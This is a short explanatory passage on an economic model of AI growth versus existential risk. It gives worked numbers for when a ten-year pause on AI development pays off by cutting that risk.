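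Society can also wait while researchers make AI safer. An online extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was sometimes the best choice. In Jones's second version, with the middle row's assumptions, if AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from 10% to about 5%. If AI would bring only the growth, lowering the risk from 4% to just under 3% is enough. The wait has to lower the risk by more in the first case because some of the people who would have lived longer die during those ten years.
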